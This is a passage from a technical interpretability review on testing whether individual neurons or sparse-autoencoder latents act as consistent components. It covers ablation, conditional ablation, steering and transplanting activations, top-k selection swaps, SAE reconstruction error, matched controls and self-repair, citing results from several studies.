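This can make a perfect component look like a code bit. In another context with inputs $(5, 1, 0.5, 4, 3)$, removing unit 1 before selection lets in unit 5 and changes the output by $(-5, 0, 0, 0, +3)$. The cosine similarity between this change and the one in the first context is $25/34 \approx 0.74$, even though unit 1 did exactly the same thing in both. Swaps also create false interactions. Removing either unit 1 or unit 2 alone lets in unit 3, while removing both lets in units 3 and 4. If the same strong unit comes in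 every time, though, its contribution appears in all the effects and makes them look more consistent than they are.

Intervening after selection isolates the unit, but it leaves $k-1$ active units, a state that the layer doesn't normally produce. This removes half of the active units when $k = 2$ but only one in 64 when $k = 64$, so with the larger $k$ the later layers receive a much more normal input. Intervening after selection is the better main test of what later layers do with the unit. Intervening before selection tests what happens when the layer loses its evidence for red and selects units again.

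The published steering result for top-k language models seems to involve swapping one unit for another. Takahashi and colleagues added between 5 and 30 to one unit's "pre-activation" at every token. When they amplified a unit they had labelled "work", the model produced text about power plants and engines. If they added the offset before selection, as "pre-activation" suggests, the amplified unit also displaced another at every token where it wasn't already active. The displaced unit was the weakest of 64, so its removal probably doesn't explain the change in topic, but the experiment doesn't test one unit in isolation.

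A swap happens more easily when a feature's *margin* is small. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines the margin as the distance a feature's score must move before the selection changes. In the first context above, unit 2 drops out if its input falls by more than 1, and unit 3 enters if its input rises by more than 1. In the five pairs of public top-k SAEs that Li tested, the cutoff was 6% to 15% of the largest score. A swap therefore adds little to the measured effect when the experimenter removes a very strong unit, but when the unit is weak, the swap's effect can be as large as that of removing the unit.

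Intervening after latents are selected in one layer can still change which latents are selected in the next. When Li zeroed one latent, the set of active latents in the next layer's SAE changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Where it changed, latents that entered or left the set made up 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. A readout in the next layer's latents would therefore show large jumps that depend on which latents were near the cutoff. Gradient estimates miss these jumps if they keep the original selection. In one pair of SAEs, selecting again after the predicted change reduced the estimate's median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

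### The part that the SAE misses

Subtracting an SAE latent's contribution $z_i d_i$ from the model's activation removes the latent without any selection in that SAE. But the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ differs from the real activation $h$ by an error $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$. In the Pythia-70M SAEs that Li used for most tests, the error makes up 12% to 15% of the variance, so it is typically more than a third as long as the activation's deviation from its average.

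One option is to keep the error and compare the normal model with a run on $h - z_i d_i$. This stays closest to what the model does. But the error may also contain part of the property, and removing the latent would then leave that part behind and make a real component look weak.

The other option is to compare two reconstructions, $\hat h$ and $\hat h - z_i d_i$. Both leave out the reconstruction error, so no information can stay hidden there. But both runs then use a degraded model, and later layers may need the missing part to use the latent at all.

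Comparing $\hat h - z_i d_i$ with the normal model is misleading because it mixes the effect of the latent with the effect of dropping the error $\varepsilon$. If dropping the error harms predictions in much the same way everywhere, every latent will look consistent. The comparison also distorts additivity, because the sum of two separate effects includes the loss of the error twice, while the joint effect includes it once.

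Keeping the error works only in the layer where the intervention takes place, because the intervention also changes the error in later layers. Li wrote predicted latent activations into a later layer together with its error from before the intervention, and measured how well this reproduced the effect on subject–verb agreement. With the more accurate latent predictions, which allowed for swaps, the result was off by an average of 0.285 logits, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no effect at all.

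### Logits, probabilities or accuracy

Logits are usually the best output to measure in these tests. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, so the experimenter should compare differences between logits, such as "red" minus "green", or subtract the average change from the effect vector.

Probabilities distort the size of effects. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1 in two contexts. A probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27, while a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.973, so the same effect looks fourteen times smaller. Log-probabilities have the same problem, falling by 0.62 and 0.017, but they are convenient for answers of several tokens because they add up over tokens.

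Accuracy is even less sensitive, since it changes only when the top answer changes. In one example from Guo and colleagues, removing ten latents raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.457 without changing the top answer. Accuracy is useful at the end, for checking whether an effect matters in practice.

Many ablation studies instead report the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. It can't test consistency because it is never negative, so an intervention that makes red more likely can get the same score as one that makes red less likely.

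Whatever the scale, the readout needs to include both the property that should change and those that should stay the same. It also needs to come after a nonlinear step, because every unit passes the tests on a linear readout.

### Controls of the same frequency and size

Some effects come simply from disturbing the model. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) controls for this. Removing 26 latents from Llama-3.3-70B made the model correct itself less often when steering had pushed it off topic. With the same prompts and random seeds, the experimenters then removed three random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26, and self-correction did not fall.

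Matching on frequency alone is not enough, because removing a frequent latent also tends to change the activation more. In Noël's data, the median change was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Dividing by the size of the change reversed one result. The rarest latents of a trained SAE had 0.68 times the raw effect of similarly rare latents in a random dictionary, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change. For groups of latents, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the size directly by adding random latents to the control group until their combined contribution is as long as that of the tested group.

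A unit can beat such controls without being a component. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired each latent that responds to a single token with five controls of similar size, and the latents did more damage than the controls even among the weakest quarter. But the controls had almost no effect on the tokens tested, so a code bit in the pattern for one of those tokens would beat them too. The matched units therefore need to go through the whole test. If their effects across contexts are as consistent as the supposed component's, the consistency comes from the readout or the intervention.

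### What to fix before the first run

Noël asks anyone who reports an ablation effect to state the token positions, divide by the size of the change, drop special tokens and give the range over different ways of fitting the SAE. A test for components needs a few more decisions in writing:

1. Name the part that the unit supposedly stands for, and the properties that should not change.
2. List the contexts, crossed with words and templates. Mark the combinations held out for the test, and include some where the unit is active without the part.
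3. Choose several token positions per latent by a rule that doesn't depend only on peak activation.
4. Choose the replacement value and one alternative, and record the change in activation each time.
5. In a top-k layer, intervene after selection. If a second run intervenes before selection, record which units enter and leave.
6. For an SAE, either keep the error in both runs or leave it out of both.
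7. Choose the logit differences to measure, for the part itself and for the properties that should stay the same.
8. Pick control units matched on frequency and size, and run them through the same contexts.
9. Decide how far the unit has to differ from the controls to count as a component, before looking at the held-out combinations.

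## Removing the unit and seeing whether the same thing breaks in every context

The most direct test is to zero the unit in every context on the list and record the changes in the score for the supposed part and in everything that should stay the same.

An average over contexts can hide whether removing a unit breaks the same thing in each one. The table below shows what happens with the sixteen coloured shapes from earlier when three units are removed one at a time. The readout is 1 if the later layers indicate the colour in question and 0 if they don't.

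| Unit removed | Colour measured | Effect for each object that turns the unit on | Average | Objects whose shape changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red unit, code A | red | −1 −1 −1 −1 | −1 | 0 of 4 |
| $c_3$, code C | red | −1 −1 0 0 0 0 +1 +1 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
| $c_4$, code C | blue | −1 −1 −1 −1 0 0 0 0 | −0.5 | 6 of 8 |

Removing $c_3$ turns each of its eight objects into a different one, yet its average effect is zero, the same as for a unit that does nothing. Unit $c_4$ is harder to rule out as the blue unit, because its effect on blue never changes sign and is the same in all four blue pictures. But removing it also damages shapes, as the last column shows, so it isn't the blue unit.

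Removing a unit from a language model has effects that vary in degree, so a useful report gives the share of contexts in which the part's score falls, the range that covers most of the effects, and the largest change in any property that should have stayed the same. It also separately counts the contexts where the part is present but the unit is inactive. Zeroing an inactive unit does nothing, so including those contexts in the average makes a unit that misses some cases look as if it has a weak effect in all of them.

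### Conditional ablation

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built a version of this test for single weights, the fixed numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. It runs on ordinary text instead of a prepared grid. They first set a weight to zero throughout a body of text and measure how much the model's average loss (its penalty for poor predictions) rises. A language model then reads the passages where the predictions changed most and writes a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". Finally, they set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule holds, and measure how much smaller the rise in loss is.

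Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let $L_f$ be the loss with the weight removed everywhere except where rule $f$ holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss with it removed only where $f$ holds. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

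A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and $1 - \text{inverse}$, and it must be at least 0.75 for the rule to pass. The rule "always" would score 1, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also cap a rule's *coverage*, the share of positions in the text where it holds, at one half. A rule that holds at random positions recovers a share of the damage about equal to its coverage, so the cap limits its score to about 0.5.

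The inverse usually adds little to the recovery. Suppose removing the weight does total damage $D_f$ where the rule holds and $D_{\neg f}$ elsewhere, and removing it at one position doesn't affect the loss at another. Then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{D_f}{D_f + D_{\neg f}} = 1 - \text{inverse}(f).$$

The published examples come close to this, with values such as 0.27 and 0.73 for one weight and 1.22 and −0.22 for another. A recovery above 1 can mean that removing the weight improved predictions outside the rule, so the total damage combines effects with opposite signs. It can also be numerical noise if the total damage is tiny.

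The rules have to work on text that wasn't used to write them. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the original text and the percentage that passed reliably across ten fresh samples.

| Model | Original text | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, about 99% of weights zero | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, about 98% of weights zero | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
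| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, the dense models seem to have a fair number of weights with a clear role, but almost none of those weights pass the test on new text.

Failing to find a rule is weak evidence for a code bit, because the search may have allowed too little context. One weight in the Python model helps determine whether a quotation mark closes a string. When rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98. When they could also use the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83.

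The experimenter applies the method to a unit by zeroing its activation wherever the rule fails and leaving it unchanged wherever the rule holds. The result for a unit doesn't follow from the results for its weights. For example, one neuron in the Python model is active on numbers, but separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers describe its nine input weights.

The pass criteria also need to be stricter. If a unit is active on one token in sixteen, a coverage cap of one half allows rules that hold at eight times as many positions as the unit is active at, so the cap should be closer to the unit's own frequency. Even then, a code bit can pass. Suppose the sixteen shapes are equally common and each misidentified object counts as one error. Removing $c_4$ causes eight errors, four on blue objects and two on red ones. The rule "blue" scores only 0.5, but "blue or red" holds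 for half of the objects and covers six of the eight errors, so it passes with a score of exactly 0.75.

A rule that lists the eight objects of $c_3$ scores a perfect 1. This matters in practice because the most common rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found were lookups in a list of tokens. A code bit that appears in the patterns of three common words would pass if the rule listed those words. The experimenter should state the rule as a property, such as "the object is red", and hold out some objects or words that have it.

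Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their method finds when a weight matters, not what it computes. An experimenter can get closer to what a unit computes by replacing the loss with the logit difference for the part. Removing the unit should then cause damage almost entirely where the rule holds. For the properties that should survive, the denominator would be close to zero, so it is better to report the changes themselves than the ratios.

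### One or two neurons for each Sudoku cell

The clearest published case of selective damage comes from a small transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found 91 neurons in its last layer that respond when a cell is forced, meaning only one digit can still go there. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

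They collected 1,000 boards with two forced cells each. On each board, they took the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and set them to their average activation. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the correct placement in the other forced cell rose by 0.66. Both logit changes come from the same board and the same run, so a difference between contexts can't explain the gap. The damage also seems consistent across boards. A standard error of 0.084 over 1,000 boards implies a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a board with no damage would be more than four standard deviations from the average.

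These numbers aren't enough to tell what the neurons represent. An experimenter who thought one of them meant "5 in row 1, column 1" would have seen the same large drop on boards where 5 was the right digit, even though the neuron's output weights raise all nine digits of its cell almost equally. The earlier layers had already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases, and the neuron makes the model fill that cell now. To distinguish the two interpretations, the experimenter has to measure the other digits as well.

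The consistency across boards is weaker evidence than the selectivity, because the readout is linear apart from a normalisation step. Kniazev and Fijalkow also ablated three attention heads in the middle layers, each of which enforces the rules in one region of the board. The logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the head's own region and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in a comparison region. These effects are smaller but still selective after passing through several nonlinear layers.

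### Ablating groups of units across tasks

In large language models, most of the evidence comes from ablating many units at once. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they used gradients to find the most important 0.1% of neurons. They replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

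| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Replacing the neurons' activations with zeros or with averages gave similar results. Because the ablated neurons came from one task and the damage appeared in others, a single template can't explain the result. But the result is about groups of neurons, and a group can be selective even if none of its neurons is a component. For example, if a model used arbitrary patterns over one set of neurons for all its arithmetic, ablating that set would damage arithmetic and spare grammar, even though each neuron was only one bit of an arbitrary code.

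*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used six tasks and five models to compare the units that matter most on each example with a shared set for the task, made up of units that matter on at least half of the examples. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that contain the neurons), the shared set typically covered 78% to 89% of the important units on an example, depending on the attribution method. When they were single neurons, it covered about 4%. So most neurons that matter for one addition problem don't matter for most others. Code bits would produce this pattern, but so would components for something narrower than the task, such as a particular digit.

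The same study found that heads and blocks fail in the opposite way. On most tasks, ablating the task's own set reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set. But compared with ablating another task's set, it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more under one attribution method and 5.4 points more under the other. Most of these heads and blocks matter for every task, so the comparison with a random set shows that they are necessary, but not that they are specific to any one task. The controls for a red unit therefore need to include units for other colours.

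In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran a necessity test in networks closer to those with top-k layers. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand, and each layer keeps only the largest quarter of its activations by magnitude. For each of 20 small Python tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other single channels) that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average. These sets were about sixteen times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss. To test necessity, they then ablated only the nodes in the set, and performance on the task collapsed.

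Some of these nodes look like components. To close a string with the right quotation mark, the model uses one neuron that is positive after either kind of opening mark, and another that is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. But the necessity test removes the whole set of nodes at once, on prompts from a single task. Gao and colleagues report that only some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, and that concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other work. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that the small sets don't reflect how the full model does the tasks. Passing the necessity test therefore doesn't show what each node contributes when the whole network is running.

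### Components whose removal does little

A genuine component can fail the test because it has a duplicate or because later layers compensate for its removal. Gao and colleagues found a duplicate in the task of counting nested brackets, where two attention layers write nearly the same signal to one channel. Zeroing the second layer's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. The same replacement can help check any two units that seem to be duplicates.

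Backups that compensate for a loss are harder to find. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". As *Conditional Co-Ablation* recounts, the logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57, and removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with these eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

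McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole layers do this too. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and might be expected to produce backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on text from the whole training distribution. They found that compensation is widespread but imperfect and noisy, and traced part of it to a few neurons that normally erase what earlier layers have written.

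*Every Ablation Is a Dose* develops that last observation into a general account. In this account, the later units already oppose the earlier unit's signal in the intact model, and removing the earlier unit takes away that signal rather than causing them to react to the loss. In four language models judging whether statements are true or false, the study weakened the signal of one or two key neurons by controlled amounts and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. The contributions of 68 changed approximately in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it.

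If this account is right, self-repair is less of a problem for a consistency test than for a test of importance. If a unit adds $s$ to a score and later units subtract $gs$, removing the unit lowers the score by $(1-g)s$. With $g = 0.6$, the unit's effect looks 60% smaller than it is in every context. However, this proportionality has only been shown within the signal's normal range, and zeroing a neuron can take the signal far outside that range. A backup that only becomes active in some contexts would make the effects inconsistent as well as small.

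*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no measurement of single units in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. The proposed method measures each candidate's effect with the primary heads in place and again with them removed, then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the experimenters instead removed random sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the growth is specific to the heads that the backups replace.

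If removing a red unit has a weaker effect than expected, the experimenter can leave it out, retest the other units, and look for any whose effect on red has grown. If removing both the red unit and that second unit eliminates red in every context, the first result was weak because the second unit acted as a backup. This doesn't by itself show that the red unit is a component, because a code with redundant bits can also hide the loss of one bit.

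### Code bits whose removal does damage everywhere

If we counted only wrong answers, $c_3$ would appear necessary for all eight objects that use it, just as the red unit would appear necessary for all red objects. Removing any bit shared by many patterns can produce this result, and so can removing a unit unrelated to the property being tested.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capitals, each with two cities to choose from. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The same neuron had the largest effect in all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Zeroing the 12 neurons also lowered the lead by 24% in ten new questions, so by the usual standards they would seem to encode something about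 capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the answers didn't change. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all of the questions, whichever capital was correct. The neurons may still encode something that all the prompts share, such as the two-option format, but testing that would require prompts without the shared feature.

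Changing different units can also cause the same error. Yavuz tested questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one ("Paris"). In 17 of the 28, two sets with no neuron in common could each cause this error on their own. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. So a changed answer may mainly show that the model was close to changing it, and two sets of units that both turn "Paris" into "France" don't necessarily encode the same thing.

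Even a unit that is necessary for exactly the right task may not contribute the same thing each time. Hoang and colleagues selected SAE latents that were active across a range of copying tasks and found that ablating them together lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size. But they point out that a latent can be active on every copying prompt and still change the scores of different words, depending on which token the model has to copy.

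## Raising or transplanting a unit's activation and seeing whether the same thing appears

If a unit stands for red, turning it on in a picture with nothing red in it should make the later layers respond as if red were there, whatever else the picture shows. This test can find components that removal misses, because a duplicate can make up for a missing red unit but can't mask the effect of turning one on. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose it over ablation for that reason in *Many Are My Names*. In a preliminary check, removing one SAE latent rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

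To steer an SAE latent with output direction $d_i$ and peak activation $m_i$, the experimenter replaces the model's activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha\, m_i d_i ,$$

in many contexts and for several values of $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ adds as much as the latent's highest observed activation. *Transplanting* copies the unit's value on one input, the source, into the run on another, the target. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, call this an interchange intervention. The value is one that the unit takes on a real input, although its combination with the target's other active units may still be new to the model.

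### Moving red into a triangle

With the sixteen coloured shapes, transplanting the unit's activation from a red square into a triangle should give a red triangle. The table shows which objects the later layers detect after the transplant.

| Moved from a red square | Into a green triangle | Into a blue triangle | Into a yellow triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red unit | red and green triangle | red and blue triangle | red and yellow triangle |
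| A: all four colour units | red triangle | red triangle | red triangle |
| B: $b_1$ | green triangle | red triangle | green triangle |
| B: $b_1$ and $b_2$ | red triangle | red triangle | red triangle |
| C: $c_1$ | red circle | blue square | yellow square |

Turning on even a perfect red unit doesn't produce a clean red triangle, because green stays on. Moving all the colour units solves this, but code B then also gets a perfect result, so the method tests only the group. A test of a single unit should check whether the score for red rises and the shape stays the same, without requiring the old colour to disappear.

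Raising the unit $c_1$ can also give a clean but misleading result. Raising it in a green square completes the pattern for a red square, as a red component should. Seven objects that aren't red have $c_1$ off, and raising it turns three of them red, including the green square. But the other two also change shape. The green triangle becomes a red circle, and the blue circle becomes a red star. Raising $c_1$ in the red triangle gives a yellow circle.

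### RAVEL's double requirement

RAVEL, the benchmark that transplants facts between entities, such as from Tokyo to Paris, averages two scores to get its overall score. *Cause* is how often the model's answer changes to the source entity's value on prompts about the target attribute. *Iso* is how often the answer stays the same on prompts about each of the other attributes, averaged over those attributes.

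The benchmark has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, and four other types of entity, such as verbs and occupations. Huang and colleagues held out a quarter of the entities for testing in one version and a quarter of the prompt templates in another, so a unit that fits only a few cities or one template will fail.

Cause and Iso are more informative reported separately than averaged into an overall score, because a unit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, and so scores 50%. In Llama 2 7B, replacing the whole activation vector at the city's last token scored 40.5% on held-out entities. Sets of SAE latents scored 48.6%, sets of neurons chosen by a learned mask scored 52.2%, and a learned subspace trained on both requirements scored 60.1%. The SAE sets thus scored slightly worse than no intervention. The SAE's reconstruction error may partly explain this, since it disturbs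 the model whichever latents the experimenter moves.

A low Iso can also come from a link between the attributes. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, though they could separate language from continent. Huang and colleagues found interference in both directions. If later layers worked out the language from the country, changing even a perfect country component would change both, but this would not explain why changing the language also affected the country. Iso also varied by layer, rising from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16 for the best method's country feature.

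*SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test to SAEs by training a mask that selects which latent values to move from Tokyo to Paris. *C²R* (2026) uses the same benchmark to check that a new training method for top-k SAEs doesn't make attributes harder to separate. The mask can select many latents, so a good score shows that the SAE separates country from language, but not that any single latent represents the country. Testing one latent requires a mask that selects only that latent.

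### One story prompt in a top-k language model

The steering evidence for networks with top-k layers comes from Takahashi and colleagues, who raised the activation of one unit at a time by 5 to 30 in a 24-layer model. They picked units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most, and had the model continue "Once upon a time," for up to 128 tokens.

| Label | Unit | What the continuation is about |
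|---|---|---|
| none | – | two brothers |
| work | 894 in layer 22 | a power plant and an engine |
| number | 1439 in layer 19 | almost nothing but number words |
| history | 44 in layer 18 | people whom the Greeks and Romans called "primitive" |
| science | 218 in layer 17 | scientists trying to understand a changing world |

These continuations show that raising a unit can change the topic, but they all start from the same prompt, so they don't show that the same change appears in other contexts. The label of the "work" unit is also doubtful. Takahashi and colleagues traced unit 894 through training and found that it came to respond selectively to the token "work" in nearly every layer. Yet the published continuation is about machinery and never uses the word. The unit may represent physical work, or the offset may have favoured some other pattern that the unit belongs to.

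Repeating the experiment with a recipe, a business letter and a football report would help tell these apart. Even then, consistent results would be weaker evidence for the "work" unit than for the "science" unit, because only two layers follow layer 22 and a readout that close to the output may be nearly linear.

### Inputs that steer the wrong way

Researchers have measured more carefully how consistently steering vectors work across inputs. A steering vector is usually the average difference between a model's activations on two kinds of answer, such as honest and dishonest ones. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built one for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and, for each question, measured how steeply the intended answer's logit rose relative to the other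 answer's as the strength increased. In several datasets, this slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on those questions.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Vectors built from each of seven prompt types worked on average, but they shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type. The share varied even more between datasets, from 3% to 50%.

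Steering that backfires on about half of the questions can still have a perfectly consistent effect. Suppose a vector simply makes the model more likely to answer "Yes". If "Yes" is the intended answer to half of the questions, steering works on those and backfires on the rest. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. In some datasets, the letter or word of the intended answer explained much of the variation in steerability, even though they had balanced both when building the vectors. So before treating a unit with many reversals as a code bit, an experimenter should check whether the reversals correlate with something simple like the answer's position, because the unit may be a component with the wrong label.

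Braun and colleagues also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. In a follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

The percentages don't carry over to single units, because a steering vector usually combines the output directions of many units and can be unreliable even if each of them is a component. An experimenter can still apply the same method to a single unit by measuring the slope over several strengths in each context, then reporting the share of contexts where the slope has the wrong sign. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies the reliability of steering single SAE latents on a suitable scale, with 300 latents and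 2,048 contexts in each of three models.

### Two directions and two temperatures

When the readout is free text, the experimenter also has to separate the effect of the unit from the randomness of sampling. Danilov and colleagues steered latents in Gemma 3 4B at $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = -2$ on twelve prompts: four questions to the model about itself, four role-play prompts and four story requests. For each prompt and direction, they generated one text at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and two at temperature 1, where it samples.

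This gives 72 texts per latent, in six groups of twelve, one for each combination of prompt type and direction. A second language model compared the texts with unsteered ones and described what had changed in each group. A latent passed if, in at least two groups, at least ten of the twelve texts showed the effect. A human annotator checked a sample of 191 texts and agreed with about 90% of the effects the model reported.

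Steering in both directions shows whether lowering the unit reverses the effect of raising it. However, an SAE latent's activation is never negative, so steering at $\alpha = -2$ goes far beyond removing the latent and may add something new. For example, raising some latents made stories more vivid, but lowering them made the model comment on the story as an AI assistant.

The pass rule is easy to meet by chance. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions per layer with the same procedure, scaling them to the peak activations of real latents. In the three layers they tested, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 random directions passed. If we also require a consistent effect in at least four of the six groups, only about 11, 7 and 3 still pass. Roughly three quarters of the real latents that passed the original rule also meet the stricter one, although Danilov and colleagues had already filtered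 those latents by when they were active. A strong, repeatable effect on one type of prompt is therefore poor evidence for a component.

### Units that detect and units that drive

A unit can also seem inert because the experimenter is measuring the wrong output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores a latent using the 20 tokens that its output direction would raise most if it fed straight into the logits. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The *output score* measures how much the highest-ranked of the 20 gains in rank and probability when the experimenter strongly raises the latent's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

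Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and the pattern was reversed in the last third.

One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at medium strength had no visible effect, but at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A component for "the last word was *primary*" should have this effect. The output score doesn't capture the effect because it is based on the word "primary" itself, whereas the latent helps to predict the next word.

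If a unit detects something in the input, the experimenter should measure the effects that input normally has. For a unit that responds to the word "primary", for example, adding the word to the prompt shows which effects to expect. If raising the unit's activation doesn't produce them, the later layers may not use the unit on these prompts, and steering can't show what kind of unit it is.

Latents that detect a feature sometimes also drive the related behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited camera images to turn a traffic light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Raising the latents that responded most to these edits also tended to change braking in the expected direction. But in language models, activations are a poor guide to which latent will have the largest effect. Guo and colleagues steered candidate latents by their maximum activation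 in 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking the latents by activation statistics put the one with the largest effect first in only 3 of the 28 combinations, while ranking them by gradients did so in 16.

Researchers disagree about how much the output score helps. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, where a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2. The AxBench paper had reported 0.191 for SAE steering in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 by keeping only latents with high output scores. Their own run without this filter scored 0.293, so filtering slightly less than doubled the AxBench score. In another layer, filtering raised it only from 0.387 to 0.470.

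Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much of the improvement from better labels. They matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each latent. For several forums, the results roughly matched the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. So latents chosen by when they are active can steer well if the labels are good. But these ratings are averages over 20 instructions, so a latent that works very well on half of them can score the same as one that works moderately well on all of them.

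### How far to push

The strength needed to produce an effect varies from latent to latent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured the strength at which raising each of 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B changed one behaviour by a set amount. For 88 of them, this strength was between 2 and 10, with a median of 3. The other 12 did not produce the change within the tested range. Using the same strength for every unit would make some components look inert and raise others much too far.

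Very strong steering can make any unit look consistent. Most language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. If the experimenter adds $\delta d_i$ to $h$, where $d_i$ has length 1, the later layers read something close to

$$\frac{h + \delta d_i}{\lVert h + \delta d_i \rVert} ,$$

which approaches $d_i$ as $\delta$ grows, whatever $h$ was. If $d_i$ is at right angles to $h$ and $\delta$ is ten times the length of $h$, the original context makes up only 1% of the squared length. Every prompt then gives nearly the same output, for a random direction as much as for a component. Properties that should stay the same reveal this problem, because they disappear too.

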